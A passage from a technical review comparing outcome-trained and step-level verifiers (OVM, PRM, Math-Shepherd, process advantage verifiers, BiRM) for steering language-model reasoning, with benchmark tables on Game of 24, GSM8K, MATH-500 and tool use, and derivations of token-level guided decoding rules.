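Calling a value a correctness score can lead to odd uses of it. Wang's group rank finished solutions by their lowest step score, which makes sense for correctness because one wrong step invalidates a proof. But if the scores were exact values, the last one would be the best estimate of success, and ranking by the lowest would penalise a solution for getting through a difficult passage. Real scores are noisy, so using the lowest may still work well in practice.

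### What a model learns, and from how many labels

Step verifiers are trained towards different targets. Pan and colleagues group OmegaPRM, PQM and StepWiser with Math-Shepherd as models whose training labels come from rollouts. They also describe ReasonFlux-PRM, which combines a GPT-4 judge's score for soundness with measures of how well a step fits its neighbours and the final response. The table lists what each would learn from unlimited data.

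| Step verifier | Source of labels | Quantity learned |
|---|---|---|
| Lightman's verifier | people | validity |
| Yu's first verifier | rules or a judging model | validity |
| Yu's second verifier | rules or a judging model | validity and helpfulness together |
| Math-Shepherd, soft labels | rollouts | value for the completer |
| Math-Shepherd, hard labels | rollouts | chance that at least one of N completions succeeds |
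| OmegaPRM, PQM, StepWiser | rollouts | value, or an ordering of steps by value |
| ReasonFlux-PRM | judging model and text comparisons | a mixture of soundness, coherence and fit with the final response |

"Outcome against process" therefore mixes the question of which quantity the model learns with the question of how many labels it gets per solution. An OVM and Math-Shepherd differ mainly in the number of labels. Both use only final answers, but an OVM gets one outcome per solution, whereas Math-Shepherd gets eight for every step, which takes 40 extra completions for a five-step solution.

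The extra labels seem to help. Wang and colleagues trained an ORM on the same sampled solutions and compared it with Math-Shepherd at choosing among 256 finished solutions from a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model. Math-Shepherd scored 44.5% against the ORM's 40.4% on MATH-500, and 93.2% against 91.8% on GSM8K. Neither model was trained on labels of step correctness, so the gap cannot come from checking the reasoning. It could reflect the extra completions or the different way of scoring a finished solution. The test did not involve guided decoding.

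The third premise therefore does not hold for verifiers trained on rollouts. The remaining advantage claimed for the OVM over these verifiers is that it learns the same kind of quantity from far fewer completions.

### Value and advantage

Value and advantage rank candidates in the same order if they all extend the same partial solution, because the advantage is each candidate's value minus the same V(s). The choice between them therefore makes no difference in a search with b = 1, which keeps one partial solution at a time.

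Value and advantage can rank candidate steps differently when the candidates extend different partial solutions. Suppose one step lowers the value from 0.8 to 0.7 and another raises it from 0.3 to 0.5. The first step has the higher value (0.7 against 0.5), but the second has the higher advantage (+0.2 against −0.1).

If the generator will finish the chosen solution without further guidance, choosing by value is right, because the step with a value of 0.7 has the better chance of leading to a right answer. This also holds when two partial solutions are kept. Suppose the first prefix offers another step with a value of 0.68. If the generator completes each partial solution once, independently, the two steps from the first prefix give a 1 − 0.3 × 0.32 = 90% chance of at least one right answer. Replacing the 0.68 step with the step that made progress, which has a value of 0.5, lowers the chance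 to 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 85%.

A case for advantage therefore needs either imperfect values, which are the norm, or further selection later in the search. If a value model overrates the first prefix and all its continuations by 0.3, it might score the prefix at 0.8 and its continuation at 0.7 when their true values are 0.5 and 0.4. The search then prefers that continuation to one from another prefix that is correctly scored at 0.5. The advantage is still −0.1, because subtracting one score from the other cancels the error.

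Computing advantage by subtraction cancels errors that a prefix and its continuation share, but it also amplifies errors they don't share. Near a value of one half, a single estimate from eight rollouts has a standard deviation of 0.18. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard deviation of 0.25, which is larger than either change in the example.

### Progress as another model sees it

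In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for advantage. In their example, a beam holds two partial solutions, and the generator writes three next steps in total. One step from the first partial solution lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and one from the second raises it by 0.20. Ranking by value keeps the harmful step and drops the second partial solution. They argue that a search with a limited beam should sometimes explore a partial solution that is making progress, and they grant that the problem does not arise on every question or with an unlimited beam.

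Their method does not replace value by advantage. It scores a step by

V(s′) + α × A(s, s′),

where V is the generator's value, A is the advantage as measured by rollouts from a second model, and α sets the weight of progress. They call the second model the prover, and a network trained to predict its advantages a process advantage verifier (PAV). If the prover were the generator itself, the example above would give 0.7 − 0.1α for the first step and 0.5 + 0.2α for the second. Progress would decide the choice only at α above two thirds.

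The prover has to be of moderate strength. A very weak prover fails from almost any point in a solution and a very strong one succeeds from almost any point, so the advantages of both are close to 0. For example, a very strong prover would solve the problem equally well before and after a step that only restates the question.

Sampling K solutions and keeping a correct one if there is one gives a prover whose strength can be adjusted through K. Its value is 1 − (1 − V)^K, where V is the generator's value. The same formula applies to Math-Shepherd's hard labels, with N in place of K, so choosing N also sets the strength of the prover. If a step raises the generator's value from 0.2 to 0.3, its advantage is 0.10. With K = 4, the prover's value rises from 0.59 to 0.76, an advantage of 0.17. With K = 32, both values exceed 0.999 and the advantage almost vanishes.

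The experiments used Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH. The researchers trained one network to predict the generator's value and another to predict the prover's advantage, with K = 4. Beam search selected steps by the weighted sum of the two predictions, with three candidates for each partial solution in the beam, and chose the final answer by value alone. Beam search was 8% to 10% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM. The paper gives conflicting figures for the computation saved. The abstract gives a factor of 1.5 to 5, while the main text gives 10 for the two smaller models and 5 for the largest, compared with best-of-128.

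This headline comparison changes the search method, the number of labels and the quantity at once. A comparison with beam search guided by the generator's value alone is more relevant. The combined score needed about an eighth of the computation that this search did, and its beams contained a right answer for more problems. Adding another term to a learned value improved the search, which is evidence against the simple form of the second premise.

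The gain depended on the prover. With the 2-billion-parameter generator, K = 4 worked better than K = 2 or K = 32. In another test, the three Gemma models served as provers for one another. The best prover for the 2-billion model was the 9-billion model, and the best for the 9-billion model was the 27-billion model. The 27-billion model did better with the weaker 9-billion model as its prover than with itself. Advantages computed with a different model were thus more useful than the generator's own advantage, which adds little to its value scores.

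PAVs still learn from final answers, because their labels come from rollouts. Setlur and colleagues tested how best to divide a fixed sampling budget between solutions and rollouts. Sampling many different solutions with few rollouts per step worked better when the budget was small, while a large budget was better used on more rollouts per step to reduce noise in the labels. An OVM is the extreme case of the first strategy, with many solutions and no extra rollouts, so this result supports using one when data are scarce.

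### A theorem about training

Setlur's group also used PAVs as rewards in reinforcement learning, which raised accuracy by more than 6% over outcome rewards alone. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give a theoretical reason why advantages are safe rewards. They prove that a generator trained to maximise the sum of its steps' advantages has the same optimum as one trained to maximise right answers, whichever model the advantages come from.

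For step-by-step text, the proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Let a solution pass through partial solutions s₀, s₁, …, s_T, where s₀ is the question and s_T is the finished solution, and let V be the value for any fixed model. Then

(V(s₁) − V(s₀)) + (V(s₂) − V(s₁)) + … + (V(s_T) − V(s_{T−1})) = V(s_T) − V(s₀).

V(s_T) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. V(s₀) is the same for every solution to the question, so the total reward is the outcome minus a constant. No detour can increase it. If the advantages come from a trained network, the possible loss grows with the number of steps and with the network's error. It also grows if the training data seldom cover the states the new generator reaches.

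Summing the values of a solution's steps can reward a wrong solution more than a right one. Suppose a right solution has values of 0.3, 0.4 and 1, for a total of 1.7, and a wrong solution that looks promising for three steps and then fails has values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0, for a total of 2.7. A generator trained with these totals as its reward would learn to produce promising steps for as long as possible.

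Jia and colleagues prove this with a problem of two choices. The first choice leads to position B or position C. The second choice gives a reward of 1 or 0 at B, and 2/3 or 1/2 at C, so the best plan is to go to B and take the 1. The values come from a poor player who always takes the worse option at the second choice, so B has a value of 0 and C has a value of 1/2. With the better option at the second choice, the player's values sum to 0 + 1 = 1 through B, but 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 through C. Training on values therefore leads to C and a reward of 2/3, which is 1/3 less than the best plan gives. The player would go to B at the first choice, so the starting value is 0. The advantages then sum to 0 + 1 = 1 through B and 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 through C, so training on advantages leads to the best plan.

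The theorem applies to training and does not carry over to decoding. A search that picks the first step by advantage alone picks C, with an advantage of 1/2, over B, with an advantage of 0, just as a search by value would. The guarantee covers the sum over a whole solution, but a search has to choose a step before the later steps exist.

The theorem also does not favour advantage over value in a beam. The advantages a partial solution has collected so far add up to V(s) − V(s₀), by the same cancelling sum. All candidates for a question share V(s₀), so ranking them by total progress is the same as ranking them by value. Setlur et al.'s score differs from value only because it gives extra weight to the latest step and measures progress with another model. The support for that score comes from their experiments, not from this theorem.

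### Adding a backward score to a forward one

*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) combines value with validity instead of advantage. Its model, BiRM, has two outputs. One estimates whether the steps so far are correct and is trained on labels from DeepSeek-V3, used as a judge. The other estimates the chance of a right final answer and is trained on labels from eight rollouts per step. The search score is the first output plus a weight β times the second.

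BiRM adds a correctness score to an estimated chance of success, an idea taken from A*, a classic shortest-path method that adds the cost of the path so far to an estimate of the remaining cost. The analogy is loose, because the sum in A* estimates the length of a whole path, while the sum in BiRM has no comparable meaning. If the value V(s) were exact, the correctness score would be redundant for reaching right answers, because V(s) already accounts for how much each earlier error matters. BiRM can therefore improve on value only where learned values are wrong.

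Value estimates are evidently wrong often enough that predicting step correctness as well helps. BiRM, which has separate outputs for correctness and value, reached 46.1% on MATH-500 in beam search with K = 100 and a generator based on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 42.3% for a step verifier and 41.1% for an ORM. With a generator based on Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 62.5%, 60.7% and 60.1%. Pan and colleagues report that DuaShepherd, which also has separate outputs for the two, did better than value alone.

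Of the two baselines, the ORM guided the search better than the step verifier in 11 of 12 settings on GSM8K (three generators and four search sizes), while the step verifier was better in 11 of 12 on MATH-500. Most margins were under two points, but the pattern suggests that outcome labels suffice for short problems and that judged steps help more on longer ones.

Chen and colleagues also varied the labels for the forward output, which separates the effect of the choice of quantity from the effect of the number of labels. These tests involved selecting from 512 finished MATH-500 solutions.

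| Scoring model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 58.4% | 41.8% |
| Correctness and value, copied outcome labels | 61.1% | 44.2% |
| Correctness and value, hard rollout labels | 62.8% | 45.4% |
| Correctness and value, soft rollout labels | 63.4% | 45.6% |

Adding a value output that was as easy to train as an OVM gained 2.7 and 2.4 points. Replacing its copied labels with soft rollout labels added another 2.3 and 1.4 points but required eight completions per step. With copied labels, spreading the samples over more questions also helped. In a choice among 128 solutions, training on eight solutions to each of 15,000 questions gave 61.3%, while training on 30 solutions to each of 3,750 questions gave 57.9%, although the number of training solutions was about the same.

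## Direct comparisons on Game of 24, school mathematics and tool use

A fair way to compare outcome labels with step labels is to train several scorers on the same solutions and change only the labels. Yu and colleagues made such a comparison in 2023, when they introduced the OVM. Their main generator, Llama2-7B, is far weaker than current models, so the absolute scores are now mostly of historical interest. The differences between the scorers still matter because the experiment kept nearly everything else the same.

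### Three scorers, one set of solutions

The researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B separately for the Game of 24 and for GSM8K. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training question, which gave 90,000 solutions for the game and 747,300 for GSM8K. From these they trained three scorers, all starting from the fine-tuned generator and all with the same training settings:

- The OVM learned from outcome labels.
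- The PRM learned from step labels that mark whether a step is valid.
- The PRM-O learned from step labels that mark whether a step is both valid and helpful.

At test time, each scorer guided a step-level beam search with K = 20 or K = 100 candidates per round and several beam sizes b. When b equals K, the search discards nothing and becomes best-of-N with N = K. The generator writes about the same amount of text at every beam size, so best-of-N is a fair baseline for the searches that prune.

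### Game of 24

Without a scorer, the generator solved 11% of the test puzzles when it always took the most probable token, and 11.7% with majority voting over 100 solutions. The table shows accuracy with a scorer and K = 20.

| Candidates kept (b) | OVM | PRM | PRM-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (no pruning) | 65.3% | 60.3% | 61.7% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 53.3% | 68.7% |
| 5 | 78.0% | 27.7% | 73.3% |
| 4 | 78.7% | 24.0% | 77.7% |
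| 2 | 76.0% | 9.7% | 78.7% |
| 1 | 76.7% | 6.0% | 72.7% |

The PRM was nearly as good as the other two at picking from 20 finished solutions, but its accuracy fell with each reduction in beam size. At a beam size of 1, it solved 6.0% of the puzzles, below the generator's unguided accuracy of 8.8%.

Under the PRM, between 6.0% and 9.2% of the final candidates were right at every beam size, about the same share as without guidance. The PRM was not moving the search towards right answers, and pruning only made the candidates more alike. At b = 1, all twenty final candidates extend one partial solution, so they are all wrong if that partial solution cannot lead to a right answer. Under the OVM at b = 1, 76.7% of the final candidates were right.

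The PRM-O did about as well as the OVM. With K = 20, the OVM scored higher at four of the five beam sizes that prune. With K = 100, the OVM scored higher at three of the eight beam sizes, the PRM-O scored higher at three, and they tied at two. The PRM-O needed fewer passes over the training data to reach this level.

The averages over three runs are all multiples of a third of a point, which suggests a test set of 100 puzzles. With so few puzzles, a difference of a few points between the OVM and the PRM-O could be due to chance, but the PRM's deficits of 55 points at b = 4 and 71 points at b = 1 are too large to be.

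As Yu's group had argued, step validity was therefore the wrong guide for decoding in Game of 24. But the PRM-O was also trained on step labels, so the result is no reason to prefer outcome labels to step labels that reflect whether a step can still lead to a correct answer.

### GSM8K

The three scorers were much closer on school mathematics. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, again with Llama2-7B as the generator.

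| Setting | OVM | PRM | PRM-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 20, no pruning | 65.5% | 66.4% | 66.6% |
| K = 20, best beam size | 69.0% | 69.6% | 71.3% |
| K = 20, b = 1 | 55.9% | 66.8% | 67.4% |
| K = 100, no pruning | 71.9% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| K = 100, best beam size | 73.8% | 72.2% | 74.9% |
| K = 100, b = 1 | 67.8% | 67.0% | 71.4% |

The PRM-O beat the OVM at all 13 beam sizes that prune. Neither the OVM nor the PRM was clearly better than the other. The PRM scored higher at all five beam sizes with K = 20, while the OVM scored higher at five of the eight with K = 100 and lower at one. At their best beam sizes, the step verifiers gained about as much from steering as the OVM did, or more.

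The OVM's accuracy of 55.9% at K = 20 and b = 1 is odd. It was also 55.9% at K = 50, then rose to 67.5% at K = 80 and 67.8% at K = 100. If noisy scores were the cause, accuracy should change gradually with the number of candidates, not stay flat and then jump by more than eleven points. An OVM trained for a stronger generator, Mistral-7B, also showed no such drop. It reached 80.1% at K = 20 and b = 1, only 2.5 points below its best. The pattern looks more like a fault at the K = 20 and K = 50 settings than a weakness of outcome labels. The published figures are not enough to confirm this, so the OVM's eleven-point deficit to the PRM in that row deserves little weight.

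The Mistral-7B results also show that steering can add little once a generator is good at a task. With K = 100, the OVM scored 84.7% both with and without pruning. Pruning raised the share of right answers among the final candidates from 52% to about 81%, but extra right answers do not help on a question where the scorer would have found one anyway.

### Does label agreement explain the results?

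Yu's group attribute the contrast to how often their two kinds of step label agree (56.9% in the Game of 24, 98.6% in GSM8K). When nearly every valid step is also helpful, a scorer that checks validity should guide decoding about as well as one that predicts whether the final answer will be correct.

The explanation fits the Game of 24 well. Every helpful step is also valid, so all of the disagreement comes from valid steps that match no correct solution. These make up 43.1% of the steps, and all have positive labels in the PRM's training data.

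The GSM8K results fit the explanation poorly. The PRM and the PRM-O learned from labels that differ on only 1.4% of steps, so they should have guided decoding about equally well, but the PRM-O did better at all 13 beam sizes. With K = 100, its lead ranged from 2.0 points at b = 50 to 4.4 points at b = 1.

A possible reason is that the agreement rate describes the steps the generator usually writes, while a search picks the highest-scoring steps out of many. Restating a fact from the question is almost always valid, whereas a new calculation may be wrong. With 100 candidates to choose from, a validity scorer could therefore favour steps that are valid but useless. The search also stopped after ten steps, so these steps could use up the limit. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the PRM-O's larger lead at K = 100.

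It is also unclear why the OVM, which looks ahead too, did not match the PRM-O on GSM8K. Yu and his co-authors suggest that the training set was small for such a varied task, and that step labels provide more information per solution. The PRM-O may also have benefited from GPT-4's knowledge of mathematics. GPT-4, a far stronger model than Llama2-7B, graded the GSM8K steps and was given the correct final answers. In the Game of 24, where a program labelled the steps, the PRM-O had no clear lead over the OVM. This result fits both explanations, because the Game of 24 is also the simpler task.

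The design is also limited because the researchers report each scorer at its best beam size, chosen on the test questions. On GSM8K, beam size affected accuracy more than the choice of scorer did. With K = 100, the OVM's accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 73.8% across beam sizes, while the best OVM and PRM-O results differed by only 1.1 points. The three repeats varied only the sampling at test time, so they do not measure how much retraining a scorer would change the results. The comparison with step verifiers used only one small generator. GSM8K has also since become easy, and the starting model for the reinforcement learning experiments in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* already scored 92.5% on it.

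### Counting the labels

For GSM8K, Yu and colleagues count 7,473 annotations for the OVM and 2,619,923 for either step verifier, about 350 times as many, to label the same 747,300 solutions. The OVM needs far fewer because each question has a single whole-number answer, so a program can label all 100 solutions to a question by matching text against one reference answer.

Step verifiers need a judgement on every step except the last in each solution, because the reference answer determines whether the last step is correct. The 747,300 solutions contain 3,359,750 steps in total, which leaves 2,612,450 judgements. Adding the 7,473 reference answers gives the published figure.

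The ratio is much smaller when one reference answer cannot be used to check many solutions. A Game of 24 puzzle can have several right solutions, so the researchers count one check per solution. This gives 90,000 outcome labels and about four times as many step labels (360,914), because solutions average four steps.

The number of labels is also a poor measure of cost. GPT-4 was given a whole solution and asked for a verdict on each step, so one request produced several labels. For human labellers, step labels can cost little more than outcome labels. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that without an easily checked answer, a person can only judge a whole solution by looking for its first mistake. That is the same work as labelling the steps up to that mistake. Outcome labels are therefore far cheaper mainly for problems whose answers are already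 known and easy to check.

### Choosing among finished solutions

Much of the evidence for step labels comes from tests in which the scorer only chooses among finished solutions. In the best-known test, Lightman's group compared their PRM800K verifier, trained on about 800,000 human step labels, with an ORM trained like an OVM on 100 solutions per problem.

A generator built on GPT-4 then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and each scorer picked one solution per problem. In the conference version of the paper, Lightman and colleagues (2024) report accuracies of 78.2% for the step verifier, 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. On 234 problems from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams, with 100 solutions per problem, the step verifier's accuracy was 72.9%, against 63.8% for the ORM.

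These results do not isolate the effect of the labels, because the training sets differed. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger, and the PRM's, PRM800K, consisted mostly of convincing wrong solutions. Final-answer checks also count solutions as correct when they reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

Lightman's group therefore ran a controlled experiment with smaller models, using the large step verifier as a stand-in for human labellers. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

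- Step labels from the large verifier, up to the first step to which it gave more than a 20% chance of being wrong.
- Outcome labels from the large verifier, which count a solution as right only if every step passes the same test.
- Outcome labels from checking the final answer.

The scorer trained on step labels was the best at choosing among 500 solutions, whatever the amount of training data. Outcome labels from the large verifier worked noticeably better than those from final-answer checks. The researchers attribute that difference to right answers reached by wrong reasoning. The same verifier also supplied the step labels, so their further advantage must come from showing where the first error is.

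They attribute this advantage to the difficulty of telling which step went wrong. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking one more attempt as wrong adds little information. A step label shows how much of the attempt was right and where it failed. Without step labels, the error is harder to locate in longer solutions. In Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024), *AutoPSV*, sampled solutions average about 4.5 steps on GSM8K and 16 on MATH. The shorter GSM8K solutions may explain why Yu's three scorers were within about a point of one another at choosing among finished solutions on that benchmark.

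### Step labels that add no new information

Lu and colleagues tested what happens when step labels come from an outcome-trained scorer. They first trained a verifier on outcome labels in the same way as an OVM. They then labelled each step by the relative change in that verifier's score f:

(f(s′) − f(s)) / f(s).

If the relative change is −0.5 or lower, the step and all later steps count as wrong. For example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.3 meets the threshold because the change is −0.625, but a fall to 0.5 does not, because the change is only −0.375. In the group's test, the rule detected 90% of the solutions with calculation errors. It required processing 127 tokens per GSM8K solution, compared with 2,808 for labels from rollouts.

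A new verifier trained on these step labels did slightly worse than the outcome verifier that had produced them. Choosing among five GSM8K solutions, it scored 59.1% against the outcome verifier's 60.7% with the weakest of three generators, 71.4% against 74.1% with the middle one, and 83.7% against 85.0% with the strongest. Labelling steps brought no gain by itself, which suggests that the step labels in Lightman's experiment helped because they contained information that final answers do not supply.

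When Lu's group continued training the outcome verifier on the derived labels, its accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points. The method also works on questions without a known answer, because the verifier can score any solution. Adding 7,000 generated questions of this kind raised accuracy by another 1.6 to 2.1 points.

Rollouts add new information because each one is a fresh attempt with its own outcome. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) retrained an ORM and a step verifier from the same base model on the Math-Shepherd data, whose step labels come from rollouts. They compared the two with two generators, two test sets and five sample sizes from 8 to 128. The step verifier chose better in all 20 cases, by 0.6 to 5.4 points. Both kinds of label ultimately rest on final answers, so the result supports having more labels per solution, not having labels for whether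 each step is valid.

### Tool use

Agents that call tools also work in steps, but a step may bring in outside information, such as a search result. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of scorer on 485 tasks that require several dependent tool calls. For the training data, GPT-4o judged the steps of generated attempts and rewrote the bad ones. This procedure imitates the benchmark's own labelling, in which a step is correct if it is a reasonable action towards the final answer. That criterion is closer to the PRM-O's labels than to validity alone.

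Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made 30 attempts at each task, and each scorer picked one. The step verifier picked a correct attempt on 42.7% of tasks and the ORM on 23.9%. When a fine-tuned version of the same model made the attempts, the step verifier reached 60.3%, about 11 percentage points ahead of the ORM.

These are large gaps, but they depend on how the researchers combined each attempt's step scores into a single score. The 60.3% comes from ranking each attempt by its highest step score. Other rules did far worse with the same verifier and attempts.

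| Score for the whole attempt | Accuracy, fine-tuned generator |
|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.3% |
| Average | 25.7% |
| Lowest step score | 23.7% |
| Product | 23.1% |

The step verifier would have been more than 20 points behind the ORM with any of the other three rules for combining step scores. In Lightman's mathematics experiment, using the lowest step score instead of the product changed the result by only 0.6 points.

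Nath's group found that using the lowest or average step score penalises an agent for a wrong step even if it recovers later. Recovery is common in tool use, because a failed call often helps the agent choose what to try next. The highest score tends to fall on a late step, which makes it a good sign that the attempt succeeded. When the highest score is used, a step verifier behaves much like a scorer that predicts the outcome from the end of the attempt.

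The lead is probably also overstated, because the researchers tested four ways of labelling steps and four ways of combining the scores on the benchmark itself, then compared the best combination with a single version of the ORM. The weakest labelling scheme gave 45.7%, below the ORM. The best one judged each step as a whole, including the tool's output, and leaving out the output lowered the result by about five points.

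### Why a scorer can choose well and steer badly

None of these tests on finished solutions measures how well a scorer would guide a search. The ToolComp rule, for example, scores an attempt by its highest step score so far, which can never fall as the attempt gets longer. If an agent takes an excellent step and then a disastrous one, the attempt keeps its high score, so the disastrous step would not lead a search to drop it.

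Validity has a similar problem. A perfect validity scorer would judge finished solutions very well, because if every step is valid, including the answer, then the answer is right. Its only mistake would be to reject solutions that reach the right answer through an error. But it would give every valid unfinished solution the same top score, even a dead end such as 4 + 9 = 13 in the Game of 24 puzzle with 4, 9, 10 and 13.

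A dead end is usually visible by the end of the game. A player left with 10, 13 and 13 can write a solution that ends in 24 only by miscalculating or using a number that isn't available. The generator had trained on correct solutions, so it probably wrote such false endings often. That would explain how the PRM could pick out correct solutions at the end after failing to recognise the steps that led to them.

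More candidates help with choosing but not with this kind of steering. Suppose half the valid first steps are dead ends, and so are half the valid second steps after a good start. A search with b = 1 that picks at random among valid steps will avoid both a quarter of the time, whether it has 20 candidates or 100. Best-of-N keeps improving because it needs only one right solution in the sample. In the experiment by Yu's group, raising K from 20 to 100 lifted the PRM's accuracy at choosing from 60.3% to 93.3%, while its accuracy at steering with b = 1 fell from 6.0% to 4.7%.

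A search also has to select partial solutions in every round and cannot undo those choices, whereas choosing among finished solutions takes one selection. If a scorer keeps a solvable partial solution in each round 90% of the time, the search has one left after five rounds only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time.

With exact values, a search would avoid dead ends when the only outcomes are right and wrong. Any partial solution with a value above zero has a next token whose value is at least as high, so a search that considers every next token will end at a right answer. This guarantee does not hold for every kind of reward and value. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a case in which beam search with an error-free value function discards the better opening unless the beam width is exponential in the length of the text.

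The gap between choosing and steering also appears on harder mathematics with a newer generator. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, the generator was Qwen3-1.7B, which solved 65.8% of MATH-500 on its own. Qwen3-4B was the base model for both the OVM and the step verifier. The search kept four partial solutions and sampled eight continuations of each.

| Scorer | Choosing among finished solutions | Steering a beam search |
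|---|---|---|
| OVM | 77.9% | 75.2% |
| Step verifier | 76.0% | 59.8% |

The step verifier was nearly as good as the OVM at choosing, yet the search it guided did worse than the generator alone. The paper's own model, which learns from both kinds of label, showed the same pattern when the researchers removed one kind at a time. Without outcome labels, it lost 2.4 points at choosing and 12.5 at beam search; without step labels, it lost 0.2 and 2.7. The version with only step labels did worse at beam search even though it was slightly better at finding errors in solutions, scoring 58.3% on ProcessBench against 56.2% for the version with only outcome labels.

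This comparison is less controlled than the one by Yu's group, because the step labels and outcome labels came from different datasets. The step labels were a fifth of PRM800K, which contains solutions from a GPT-4-based generator of 2023 and mostly stops labelling at the first error. The outcome labels covered other solutions, which a judging model had filtered for quality, so part of the OVM's advantage may come from better training data. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a larger step verifier trained on far more step labels, reached 74.0% in the same search on MATH-500, almost level with the OVM. On Gaokao, it scored 55.6% and the OVM 64.8%. The PRM800K verifier's collapse on MATH-500 therefore seems largely due to its training set, but the Gaokao result suggests that more step labels do not always bring a step verifier level with an OVM.

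## Guiding long reasoning token by token and block by block

Step-level beam search chooses among whole steps, which suits solutions where each line is a separate step. An OVM scores the solution after every token, so it can also guide decoding at a finer scale, by adjusting the probabilities of the next token, or at a coarser one, by choosing among blocks of thousands of tokens. The choice of scale matters for current reasoning models because their solutions are very long and have no obvious steps.

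### The token rule

Let p(z | s) be the generator's probability of writing token z after partial solution s, and let V(s, z) be the value once z is in place. The token rule multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

q(z | s) = p(z | s) × V(s, z) / (sum of p(z′ | s) × V(s, z′) over all tokens z′).

Suppose the generator has written "4 × 12 = 48 rolls, 48 − 30 =" in the baker's problem, and only three tokens can follow. The probabilities and values here are invented.

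| Next token | Generator's probability | Value after it | Product | Guided probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| 28 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.48. This is V(s), the generator's chance of success before it writes the token, because the value of a partial solution is the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by that token's probability. If the rule guides only this one token and the generator then continues alone, the chance of success rises from 48% to 85%.

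With exact values at every token, the rule never produces a wrong answer. A solution's probability is the product of its token probabilities, and nearly all the values cancel:

q(solution) = p(solution) × V(s₁)/V(s₀) × V(s₂)/V(s₁) × … × V(s_T)/V(s_{T−1}) = p(solution) × V(s_T)/V(s₀).

The value of a finished solution, V(s_T), is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With exact values, guided decoding therefore gives wrong solutions probability 0 and keeps the relative frequencies of the right ones. This produces the same distribution as sampling from the generator and discarding the wrong solutions, but without having to generate them. The guarantee no longer holds with learned values, and errors can build up from token to token.

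Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, used this rule to control the form and topic of text. They derive it from Bayes' rule: the probability of a token, given that the finished text will have some property, is proportional to the token's ordinary probability times the probability of the property once the token is added. They trained the predictor on copied labels, much as Yu's group later did with the OVM.

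In one test, the language model GPT-2 received the first line of a Shakespeare couplet and had to write a second line that scanned, rhymed and ended a sentence. Unguided, it never managed all three. Fine-tuning brought the success rate to 21%, and the token rule brought it to 44%. One guided line needed a rhyme for "fear" on its tenth syllable. "Clear" would have been a reasonable word after seven syllables, but the guided model wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable. A predictor of the finished line can reward a word like "pretty" even though it doesn't rhyme with "fear".

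Scoring every token in the vocabulary at each step would be slow, so Yang and Klein score only the 200 most probable. A reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens would still require two million scores.

### Controlled decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, add a setting for the strength of the guidance. Their rule is

q(z | s) ∝ p(z | s) × e^{λV(s, z)},

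where ∝ means "proportional to". At λ = 0 the generator is unchanged. In the example above, λ = 1 gives the token 18 a probability of 70%, and λ = 5 gives it 98.5%.

The exponential comes from a trade-off between raising the expected value of the next token and keeping q close to p. The quantity to maximise is λ times the expected value minus the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far q has moved from p. Setting the derivative to zero gives log q = log p + λV + a constant, which is the rule. It is the best choice when optimising one token at a time, using values that assume the later tokens are unguided. Mudgal's team note that optimising whole responses is a less restrictive problem.

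The two rules differ most at dead ends, where a token's value is 0. Multiplying by the value removes the token altogether. The exponential rule gives it a factor of e⁰ = 1 and gives a sure success e^λ, so a dead end remains possible at any finite λ. That may be a reasonable precaution when the zero is only an estimate.

Mudgal and colleagues also prove that, under regularity conditions, training on copied outcomes leads to a stationary point of the loss measured against the true values, provided that the training texts come from the generator itself. This supports the first premise of the case for outcome labels. In their experiments, however, when the reward was the length of the response, a model trained on copied outcomes made noisier predictions than one trained to match its own average prediction over the next token, and it was much worse at choosing among blocks.

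The paper's other method chooses among blocks. The generator writes K continuations of M tokens each, and the search keeps the one with the highest value, then repeats. This is step-level beam search with b = 1 and a fixed number of tokens in place of a step. On the length task, six candidates per block did about as well as best-of-N with 50 complete responses. On helpfulness and harmlessness, guiding every token improved little on the baselines, while guiding by blocks improved on them substantially but did not match best-of-N. Shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off, and the team tried none longer than 32 tokens.

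### Steering only at uncertain tokens

The later *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the exponential token rule only where the generator's uncertainty about the next token is above a threshold. Elsewhere, the generator writes its next token unaided. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, −Σ p(z | s) log p(z | s), which is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

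Steering between 20% and 80% of tokens gave the best results. Steering more brought no further gain and sometimes made results worse. Steering about 20% matched best-of-N with eight samples while using roughly a quarter of the computation. Steering the same share of tokens chosen at random worked less well, so it mattered which tokens were steered as well as how many. When every token was guided, stronger guidance could make the output worse.

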